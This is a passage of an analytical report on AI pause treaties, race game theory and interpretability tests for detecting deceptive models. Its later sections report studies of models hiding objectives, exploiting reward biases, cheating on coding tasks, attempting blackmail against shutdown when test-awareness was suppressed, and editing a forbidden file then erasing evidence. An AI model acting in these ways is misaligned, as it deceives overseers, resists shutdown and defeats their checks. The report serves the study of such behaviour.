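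Even with a reliable interpretability tool, a developer would still have to fix the problems it found. Suppose the tool reveals that a model is planning to deceive its users. The developer can discard the model and train another, but the same methods may well produce the same plan. The developer can instead keep training the model until the tool stops finding the plan, but Yudkowsky has long argued that training against a detector of bad intentions partly removes those intentions and partly makes them harder to detect.

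A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Take a hundred models, ten of them deceptive, and the scan from the previous section, which catches 80% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. It flags eight. If the developer throws those eight away, two deceptive models remain among ninety-two, or about 2%. If the developer instead retrains the eight until they pass, and half become honest while the other half learn to hide, then six of the hundred models are deceptive. All hundred now pass, so repeating the scan won't find the six. (Whether real models learn to hide in this way is a question for the section on experiments.)

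Optimists answer that developers have far more power over a model than parents have over a child. Developers can read and change every number inside the model, and training adjusts them all to improve its score, so a secret plan that doesn't improve the score should tend to disappear, even if nobody notices it.

But a secret plan might improve a model's training score. A model that behaves well in training in order to be trusted later scores as well as an honest one. The optimists doubt that training would often produce such a model, because they expect it to favour simple solutions, and honesty seems simpler than scheming. Better interpretability tools could help settle this, since it is a claim about what happens inside models.

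If developers can find a bad intention in a model but can't reliably remove it, the safe response is to stop using the model and stop building stronger ones by the same method. A company that expects its competitors to carry on will find that very hard to do.

### Whether a lead over China protects anyone

Amodei wanted democracies to reach powerful AI before China does. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call AI development "a race to suicide". They argue that if nobody can control a superintelligence, an American one is as deadly as a Chinese one, so building it first doesn't help. Scher and colleagues also reject the strategy of racing ahead while slowing opponents, and cite Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as a source for it.

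They also think the strategy allows too little time. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the people behind the treaty complains that plans to race ahead of China leave "only a couple months" to solve every safety problem. Amodei hoped for one or two years, of which he would spend a part. (How big the lead really is comes up in a later section.)

A lead is still useful because it gives the leader time to slow down, as Amodei proposed, if the leader is willing to. It also helps against the separate danger that AI turns out to be controllable and an authoritarian government controls it. Yudkowsky and Soares can set that danger aside only because they are so sure that nobody is close to controlling superintelligence. Someone who is less sure has to weigh both dangers.

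Their confidence also affects whether a ban would last. They expect rival governments that understand the threat to join, since no leader wants to die. They point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. But they concede that a state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

The case for a pause uses two quite different levels of risk. A 10% chance of extinction is enough for Scher and colleagues to argue that nobody should build superintelligence. It's much less clear that this risk would stop every government from cheating. Without threats, a ban would be in everyone's interest only if leaders thought disaster was close to certain.

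The plan relies on force against leaders who won't stop voluntarily. The draft treaty would let members move from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, to military strikes on AI hardware, which the other members would agree not to treat as aggression. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The threat might well deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine either of the treaty's two leading members bombing the other's data centres.

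### Whether a pause could hold

Many objections concern a pause that covers only some countries. The least cautious researchers might move to places without restrictions or secretly rent computers there. Other governments might take the chance to get ahead by investing more in AI. As those governments caught up, the countries that had paused would come under pressure to resume development, whatever the state of safety research.

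Pause advocates largely agree that rivals would catch up during a long pause that didn't cover them. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but that argument doesn't apply to a pause lasting decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused and everyone else continued, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a treaty that covers every country.

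Export controls are possible because chips are physical and come from very few suppliers, and advocates of a global halt rely on the same fact to check compliance. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* adds that the data centres behind powerful AI use as much electricity as small cities, so they are hard to hide from satellites. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one such data centre in the United Arab Emirates with freely available images.

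The treaty would require each country to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities within 120 days, where inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing. Smaller clusters could stay where they were, because even 16 H100s running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴.

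That margin would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, developers could use 10²² FLOP to train a model that takes 10²⁴ today, and they could do so without inspectors. A single discovery could also bring several years' worth of reductions at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

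So the treaty would restrict research as well as training. The research restrictions are probably its weakest part, because new ideas do not show up on satellite images. Scher and colleagues would have governments interview researchers, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers, and they point out that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could feasibly keep track of that many people, but a secret project might need only a small fraction of them.

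Progress since 2025 has created another gap. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they did not think existing models could clearly speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so controlling training seemed sufficient. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If he is right, a pause would now also have to limit how people use existing models, and Scher and colleagues had warned that this might be impossible to verify.

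A long pause could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. Critics argued in 2023 that hardware would keep improving in the meantime. If chips' performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it would be sixteen times higher after a decade, and developers could use all of that improvement as soon as the pause ended. Capabilities might then advance too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. The draft treaty would partly address this by restricting the design of better chips, but factories could keep adding to the stock of existing ones, so a sudden end to the pause could still cause a jump.

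Some critics would oppose even a pause that worked, because they fear that a global authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, and suggest keeping the powers narrow and under several countries' control. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in charge of a superintelligence. That risk is a good reason to distrust the companies, but a council led by Washington and Beijing could also be dangerous.

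The treaty's offer to China is very different from Amodei's in 2025. China would be one of two founding members of the council, with a veto equal to America's, and its companies could buy and use chips under inspection. Export controls would apply to countries that stayed out. China would therefore have something to gain by joining, while the United States would have to give up its lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

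### Whether people would want a pause that bound everyone

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and would start with smaller steps, such as building trust between governments. Amodei said in an interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that stopping the technology is "just not possible".

American public opinion may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. In a national poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Hardin reports that 73% wanted robust regulation and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but some of those who didn't choose the status quo may not oppose a race. The institute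 was also campaigning for the position that the poll favoured. The results suggest that an American politician could support a ban without alienating most voters. They don't show how many voters would keep supporting it if China seemed to be cheating, or what Chinese leaders would accept.

It is harder to know what the heads of AI companies want. In November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. In his review of that essay, Mowshowitz reads this as an objection to an American pause that China does not join. But a worldwide pause would stop authoritarian states too, so it could be desirable even if it is infeasible.

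According to Fudan University researchers, Anthropic itself has described a pause in which frontier labs in several countries would stop together, subject to effective verification. This makes it more important to know whether Amodei would welcome such a pause or merely considers it less bad than stopping alone.

The writer Scott Alexander has asked for this to be cleared up. Mowshowitz relays the request and wants Amodei to say so if he would welcome a pause with no end date on the sole condition that everyone who matters joined it. The answer would matter beyond Anthropic. Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe say many people, including investors and politicians, have told them they would like AI progress to stop but publicly ask only for what seems feasible. If enough people do this, a pause looks less popular than it is, which makes it less feasible.

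Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if everyone joined. Besides citing the risk from authoritarian states, Amodei argues that AI has enormous potential benefits, and that Anthropic can build it safely and would stop if it no longer could. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would know when to stop.

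## What formal models of AI races say about a lead

Amodei's 2025 plan needs a developer with a clear lead to be willing to use some of it for safety. It also needs a rival that can't take advantage of the delay. Economists and philosophers have studied both conditions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. (To avoid confusion with AI models, this section calls these simplified races "games".)

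### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

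A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much each team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains by undercutting the leader if

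s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, without tempting the follower to cut corners and overtake. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result, with the leader's safety capped at 1.

In this formula, a lead of 1 means that the leader could take every precaution and still tie with a follower that took none, so the lead is not a number of months.

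| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the formula, doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity. If chip controls double a lead of 0.3 but also double enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster stays at 40%. Controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. Nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China on this scale, so we can't tell from the formula whether the actual controls have made disaster less likely. But if the controls also make China more hostile, counting only the months they add to the lead will overestimate their benefit.

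The leader also has to trust the follower to act on this calculation. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, a leader that expects the follower to abandon all precautions has to cut its own safety from 0.6 to 0.3 to stay ahead.

American companies also have American rivals. All teams in the game feel the same enmity towards one another, so how careful the leader is depends only on its lead over the second-place team. In the invented dates at the start of this report, American company A was three months ahead of American company B and a year ahead of China. Holding China back further would not make A more careful, because B would still be three months behind.

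If A minds losing to China more than losing to B, the same algebra gives a separate limit on A's safety for each rival, and the lower limit applies. Suppose A leads B by 0.1 with enmity of 0.2, which allows safety of 0.5, and leads China by 0.4 with enmity of 1, which allows only 0.4. If chip controls widen the lead over China to 0.6, A's safety rises only to 0.5, because the limit for B is now the lower one.

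### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average danger when each team's capability is random. The table shows the results of their formulas for capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, with an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
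| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous because the top two are more likely to be close together. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak.

Knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is right behind it will cut corners, while a team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, chooses a level of safety that makes sense on average. Knowing no capabilities is always safest, but when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all capabilities than for each to know only its own.

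This seems to count against making AI companies reveal how capable their internal models are. But these teams choose once and never see how a rival responds, while real companies can change course when they learn what a competitor is doing.

### Rivals that can respond

That difference reverses the result about information in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a newer game in which two companies can speed up or slow down at any time. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, while a company at full speed advances at the faster rate of 1. Once the more capable company passes the threshold, both face the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until the threshold catches up with them.

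In the simplest version, the risk beyond the threshold is a constant λ. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If the two start level at the threshold, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain pacing, and both race.
- If λ is between that figure and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
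- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.75, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Faster interpretability research would therefore shorten the necessary slowdown and make companies willing to slow down at lower levels of danger.

In the middle case, the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one example that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing afterwards. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but a company that cares only about profit won't accept it.

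Hostility has a less obvious effect in this model than in the 2013 game, because it can make pacing easier to sustain. The lower boundary falls when β rises, since companies that badly damage each other's profits gain less from racing together. But β measures lost business, and a government that fears conquest may care about something else.

The game is less encouraging about using a lead to slow down. The company that is behind always races, and a leader that waits for its rival gives up its whole lead, whereas Amodei wanted to use only part of one. If safety is too far behind, the leader doesn't wait at all, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime. A profit-seeking company is therefore more likely to slow down for the last few months of safety research than for the several years that Amodei's 2025 dates imply.

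Fudenberg and Koh then let each company hide new capabilities for a fixed period before release. A company can now race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival finds out. Pacing fails at low risk whether or not companies hide anything, and at moderate risk it holds only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten that period.

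So information that encourages companies to cut corners in a single choice can discourage them from cheating in a longer relationship, which is closer to the situation of today's AI companies. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can measure each other's capabilities once those capabilities are public, and they always know where the safety threshold is. That is a lot to assume about AI.

### Whether a weaker rival would stop

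Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two countries would each find it in their own interest to stop developing superintelligence. This preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a stop, has not been through peer review. Each country chooses once between racing and pausing. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. Their game has four parameters:

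- the capability gap, Δ, between the country in front and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of a catastrophe, C, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the stronger country less sure to win.

A country that loses the race without a catastrophe gets 1 − W, so W plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 game. Unlike the 2013 game, this model allows C to be larger than 1, in which case a catastrophe is worse than losing everything to a rival.

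There are four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause, and in Preemption, both race. In Trust, each country pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise. In Subversion, the leading country pauses and the other races to overtake it.

Aditya Sinha, a policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, calls Amodei's September 2026 essay "a Subversion document". He reads it as assuming that China won't stop and trying to hold it back with export controls. He adds that, according to the preprint, Subversion ends when the laggard fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The preprint's equations allow a check. The laggard will join a pause if

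C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1,

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and P is the chance that the stronger country wins if both pause. Compute is one of the ingredients of the capability gap, so chip controls widen Δ, which raises P. The laggard then needs a higher C before it will stop. Its chance of winning a careful contest has shrunk, so it gives up less by gambling.

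The table uses W = 1 and σ = 0.1, one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot, and sets C at 3.

| Capability gap | C at which the laggard joins a pause | Outcome at C = 3 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | Trust | 0% if both pause, 15% if both race |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | Subversion | 5.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | Subversion | 2.7% |

Sinha is right about chips, and he could have made a stronger claim, because taking them away can end a situation in which both countries might have paused. He is only partly right about fear. In the game, C is a single cost that both countries share and know. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about it to future work, so the equations don't show what happens if China alone becomes more afraid. Reducing the winner's advantage, W, would also end Subversion. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard would stop if W fell from 1 to about 0.87, with C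 unchanged.

Political language therefore matters if it reflects what leaders believe. Sinha quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", which amounts to setting W at its maximum. At a gap of 0.1, the laggard would join a pause once C reached 1.65 if W were 0.7, but C would have to reach 2.8 if W were 1. Controls that widen the gap would make a pause harder, and more so if they also convince China that the United States means to dominate it.

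But Amodei has a good reply in the last column of the table. A laggard that is further behind keeps racing, but it's less likely to win and cause a catastrophe. With a gap of 0.1, the risk of catastrophe is 0% if both countries pause and 15% if they don't. With a gap of 0.2, it is 5.7%. If catastrophe is all that matters, the narrower gap is better only when the chance of both countries pausing is above about 62%. Odds that high are hard to defend when the American president opposes any slowdown. On these numbers, chip controls are a poor way to persuade a rival to pause, but they are a reasonable defence if it keeps racing.

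The figures are sensitive to assumptions. The column describes the 15% as a survey median, but Roussel and colleagues chose it themselves after looking at several surveys, and they put the median forecast for extinction at around 5%. They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing opinion polls, expert letters, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern has grown, mainly in Western countries, but not that C has passed the point at which either Washington or Beijing would stop.

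### Whether a rival would let the leader keep its lead

Chip controls can change the gap, but a rival can also change it by theft or force. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if both beliefs are true, a large lead is dangerous to hold.

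A country that was about to fall permanently under a rival's power would have a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres before that happened, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike that it hoped wouldn't start a nuclear war. It could also try to steal the rival's research or finished model. Successful theft would let it keep up and so remove the rival's lead, but preventing theft would give it more reason to attack. Important information leaked from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that an AI project could keep its secrets any better.

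According to one analysis, the leader could avoid a serious risk of war in three ways. The follower might not understand what is at stake, but that contradicts the reason for racing. The leader might hide its progress, but that is unlikely for such a big project. Or the follower might think it could still win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

This is a serious problem for a plan to build a lead and then use it to slow down, but it depends on the follower believing that the lead will be decisive. A leader that slowed down would narrow the gap, which should weaken the follower's reason to attack, provided the follower could see the slowdown and believed it was real.

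Katzke and Futerman also dispute the idea that countries are bound to race. They think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to hold back if the other will, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

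If q is the chance that the other country holds back, then holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). A country should therefore hold back if q is at least 1/9, or about 11%. That is why Katzke and Futerman believe that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. But they chose 10 as the value of joint restraint to illustrate the argument. If the value is only 3, q has to be at least 50%.

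They also give an example in which a government would go ahead and build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think both outcomes are equally bad, they will build theirs. So even in a trust dilemma, leaders need some trust in their rivals to hold back, and how much they need depends on how dangerous they think the race is.

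All of this assumes that one country can win decisively. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that no country came to rule others by winning a race to electricity or the car. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if it passed some critical point, most likely by improving itself very quickly. Developers would then have almost no time to correct one version before the next appeared.

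If such a point exists, a lead is extremely valuable, but the leader has to use it before reaching that point. If AI advances gradually, a follower a year behind has slightly worse AI, and a leader that gives up six months loses much less than it would in these games. The people most worried about losing first place should therefore also worry most about taking it carelessly.

### How long to wait, and for what

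A company can't work out from any of these games how many months it needs. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, drew up four plans, A to D, that tie the safety strategy to the lead time available. His plans are a more practical starting point, because a company with two months to spare can't carry out a two-year research programme.

Real companies also don't know when the danger will begin. The 2013 game has only one AI to build, and companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know how far they are past the safety threshold. A real company with a twelve-month lead might spend six months checking a model that turns out to be harmless, leaving only six for the dangerous one. If it waits for clearer signs of danger, it may start checking too late.

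Roussel and colleagues also assume that pausing makes a country's AI perfectly safe. That is far too optimistic for a short pause, which might leave most of the problems unsolved. If a pause reduced the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 10%, a country would have much less reason to risk falling behind.

Distillation strengthens the case for the leader slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can race at full speed whatever the leader does, but the speed of a follower that relied on distilling the leader's models would depend on the leader's progress.

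A pause can slow safety research that needs frontier models, but in Fudenberg and Koh's game, safety advances at the same rate whether or not the companies pause. If a pause deprived researchers of the models they needed and halved that rate from 0.5 to 0.25, the two boundaries in the earlier example would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 1 to 1.5, making pacing harder to sustain. A pause may slow interpretability research less, because researchers can improve many of their tools on smaller models.

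## Experiments on what interpretability can detect, and how fast it improves

One or two extra years will produce a working inspection only if the tools are already fairly close. Researchers can test how close they are by hiding a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. This is called an auditing game, and Anthropic ran the best-known one in March 2025.

### Finding a planted flaw

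Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a model that its reward models, the automatic graders that score answers during training, had a set of biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to exploit those biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong. The three that could examine the model's internals and search its training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

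Interpretability only partly explains the teams' success. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also questioned the model cleverly and searched the training data, which describe the biases in plain English. When Amodei mentioned the game a month later, he claimed only that some of the teams had "productively applied" interpretability tools.

All four teams also examined the same model, so we can't estimate from the game how often the tools would catch a flaw. That estimate would require tests on many models. Auditors would need 14 successes in a row to be 95% confident of catching at least 80% of such flaws. They would need 29 in a row for 90%, and 299 for 99%.

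The same model turned up again sixteen months later, in a paper about a new tool. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's internal activity disposes it to say, now or later. To build it, they measured how a small change in the activity at one layer of the model changes the activity at the last layer, from which the model picks its words. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts, which gives a matrix, J, for each layer. To read the activity h at that layer, they calculate

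word scores = W · norm(J h)

where norm rescales the result and W is the model's own table for turning its final activity into a score for every word. The averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one text, and leaves what the activity would tend to make the model say in general.

At the start of the planted model's answers to ordinary questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?", the lens repeatedly showed the words "reward" and "bias" among its top 25. The words never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective, and an older, cruder lens found neither word in the planted model.

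Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to look for, so their result may overstate the progress since 2025, when it took whole teams to uncover the same secret. Most words on the list were ones that one would expect from any chatbot, such as "assistant" and "chat". An auditor who didn't know the secret would have had to notice the odd ones and guess what they meant. A fair comparison would have a new team use the lens on a new model.

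Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught to cheat on coding tasks. Learning to cheat had led the model to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions, from a clean one to the safety-trained one, on 40 ordinary coding requests. When they forced the answer to begin with "I", words such as "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high in the other three versions but almost never in the clean one. So the lens detected something that a test in ordinary chat would have missed.

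The lens picked this up only on coding requests, so an auditor who tested only other prompts would have missed it. One of the three flagged versions had read documents about the cheats but had not yet practised any. The lens may therefore respond partly to what a model has read about cheating. If so, it could raise false alarms about models that have read a lot about cheating but rarely do it.

Other evidence suggests the lens does show something the model uses. In one experiment, the researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with ethical principles. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

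This result is encouraging about the lens, but it also complicates relying on it. If developers can train a model so that "honest" appears in the lens, finding "honest" there becomes weaker evidence of honesty. The model's behaviour also improved in this experiment, but the experiment shows that what the lens displays can change without anyone training on the lens itself.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens would reveal all scheming. It covers only concepts that a model could readily put into words and that fit into a single token. Most of the model's features lie outside that coverage, and a model might carry out a well-practised habit without using anything the lens covers. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the method on an open model. This is a useful check that the method works outside Anthropic, but it doesn't test the auditing results.

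### When a simpler tool won

In the same month as the auditing game, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published discouraging results on sparse autoencoders (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team had invested heavily in them and reasoned that if they might one day detect deception, they should already be useful for something. The team chose a practical task, detecting harmful requests that users disguise with jailbreaks.

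The researchers used Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters, and 4,046 training prompts. The main test used another 3,850 prompts from different sources, some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a nasty text in capital letters.

A linear probe, the classifier described at the start of this report, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, and it did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. These did worse than probes trained on the original activity, so the autoencoder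 apparently lost information that mattered.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial ways, such as ending in brackets. A detector could have learned these differences instead of learning to recognize harm. Smith and colleagues cleaned the data before the comparison, so the probe benefited too.

Even that advantage may not be unique to sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on finding bad data with simpler methods. They had wanted the autoencoders to do better, but in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they describe being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they tried hard to build a strong alternative for comparison.

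A more basic doubt is whether sparse autoencoders find the right features. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The method may work better on real models, but a catalogue of 30 million features that people can name may still lack the important ones.

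DeepMind's task favoured the probe, though, because researchers can easily collect thousands of labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. Nobody has labelled examples of frontier models scheming. Researchers can plant schemes in models and train a probe on those, but a scheme that arose by itself might look quite different inside the model. Smith and colleagues expected autoencoders to stay useful for investigating failures when researchers don't know in advance what to look for, and gave the auditing game as an example.

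They nonetheless moved their research elsewhere, and suspected that the field had put too much effort into one technique. This matters for any plan to buy time, because an extra year in 2024 might well have gone into better sparse autoencoders.

### Models that suspect a test

Frontier developers have started to use these tools on real products. Anthropic publishes a "system card" reporting safety tests with each major model, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was the first of these to include interpretability tests. Such tests can help when models recognise that they are being tested, which they increasingly do.

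The clearest example is from Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues gave it the blackmail scenario described earlier, in which an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the assistant down. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", then "threat" and "survival" when the shutdown came up. It also showed "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it said in its reasoning that this was a test.

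The researchers then removed 28 words and word fragments related to artificiality, such as "fictional" and "simulation", from the model's internal activity. Remarks about a test fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7%).

The behavioural test alone would have been misleading. If the runs are independent, 180 without a single attempt imply, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1.7%. The rate with the suspicion removed was about four times that limit. (The runs came from only six prompts, so they aren't really independent, and the limit is a little too optimistic anyway.)

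The 7% isn't an estimate of what Sonnet 4.5 would do in real life either. Removing words like "experiment" from a model's internal activity may affect more than its suspicion that it is being tested. In the great majority of the altered runs, the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. The model behaved well partly because it recognised the test and partly because of something that looks more like principle.

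Later models showed smaller effects, on different tests. Anthropic says researchers tried several interpretability methods as practical tools in the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that they also suppressed the model's representations of being tested, and saw "modest increases" in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions, but little change elsewhere. That could mean the model would behave worse in real use than in tests, or that it recognises misuse by wondering whether a request is genuine, in which case it would do so with real users too. Mowshowitz thought it should not be hard to find out which. He also reports that the suppression reduced what the model said about being tested more than what it silently recognised, so the experiment may have understated the effect.

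When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.7, deception and important omissions increased by slightly more than in earlier models, though still modestly.

Internal evidence can also help explain why a model did something odd. Early versions of Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that Anthropic initially considered too dangerous for public release, gave themselves permission to edit a file they were not allowed to touch, then removed the evidence as though tidying up. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. A separate tool that translates internal activity into sentences produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Without these internal findings, the episode might have been mistaken for harmless tidying.

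Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was only trying to finish its task by forbidden means, not pursuing a goal of its own, and the final version behaved better. This is useful to know, but researchers learned it by closely examining behaviour that had already seemed suspicious. Spotting a bad model before it does anything wrong is much harder. Anthropic has also tried to search more widely. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an automatic system that flagged transcripts during training using features for deception, cheating and test awareness. So Anthropic has found practical uses for sparse autoencoders, despite their poor results at DeepMind.

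By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, internal analysis of Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware some reckless actions were out of bounds while it took them. The analysis came closer to diagnosing the behaviour than to scoring it, but did not prevent it.

It is harder to see how much these findings affect the overall verdict. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk "very low", although the model remarked more often than its recent predecessors that it was being tested (one set of tests showed the opposite). A critic, in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, accepted that the model might be perfectly safe but thought the card was in places more reassuring than its evidence justified. The critic's reasons were that the behavioural measures might not measure what they were meant to, that the model could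 tell it was being watched, and that very similar models did the judging.

Anthropic later raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, after incidents in cyber evaluations. A mature "brain scan" should let developers revise such ratings before an incident, and that doesn't seem to have happened here.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) kept the rating of "low" for Opus 5.5, which was released on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best result so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, but says that its alignment testing still has limits. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had ten working days to test the model's ability to do AI research and did not assess its alignment. A misaligned model can pass a behavioural audit if it suspects it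 is being tested, so the good score needs support from evidence about the model's internals.

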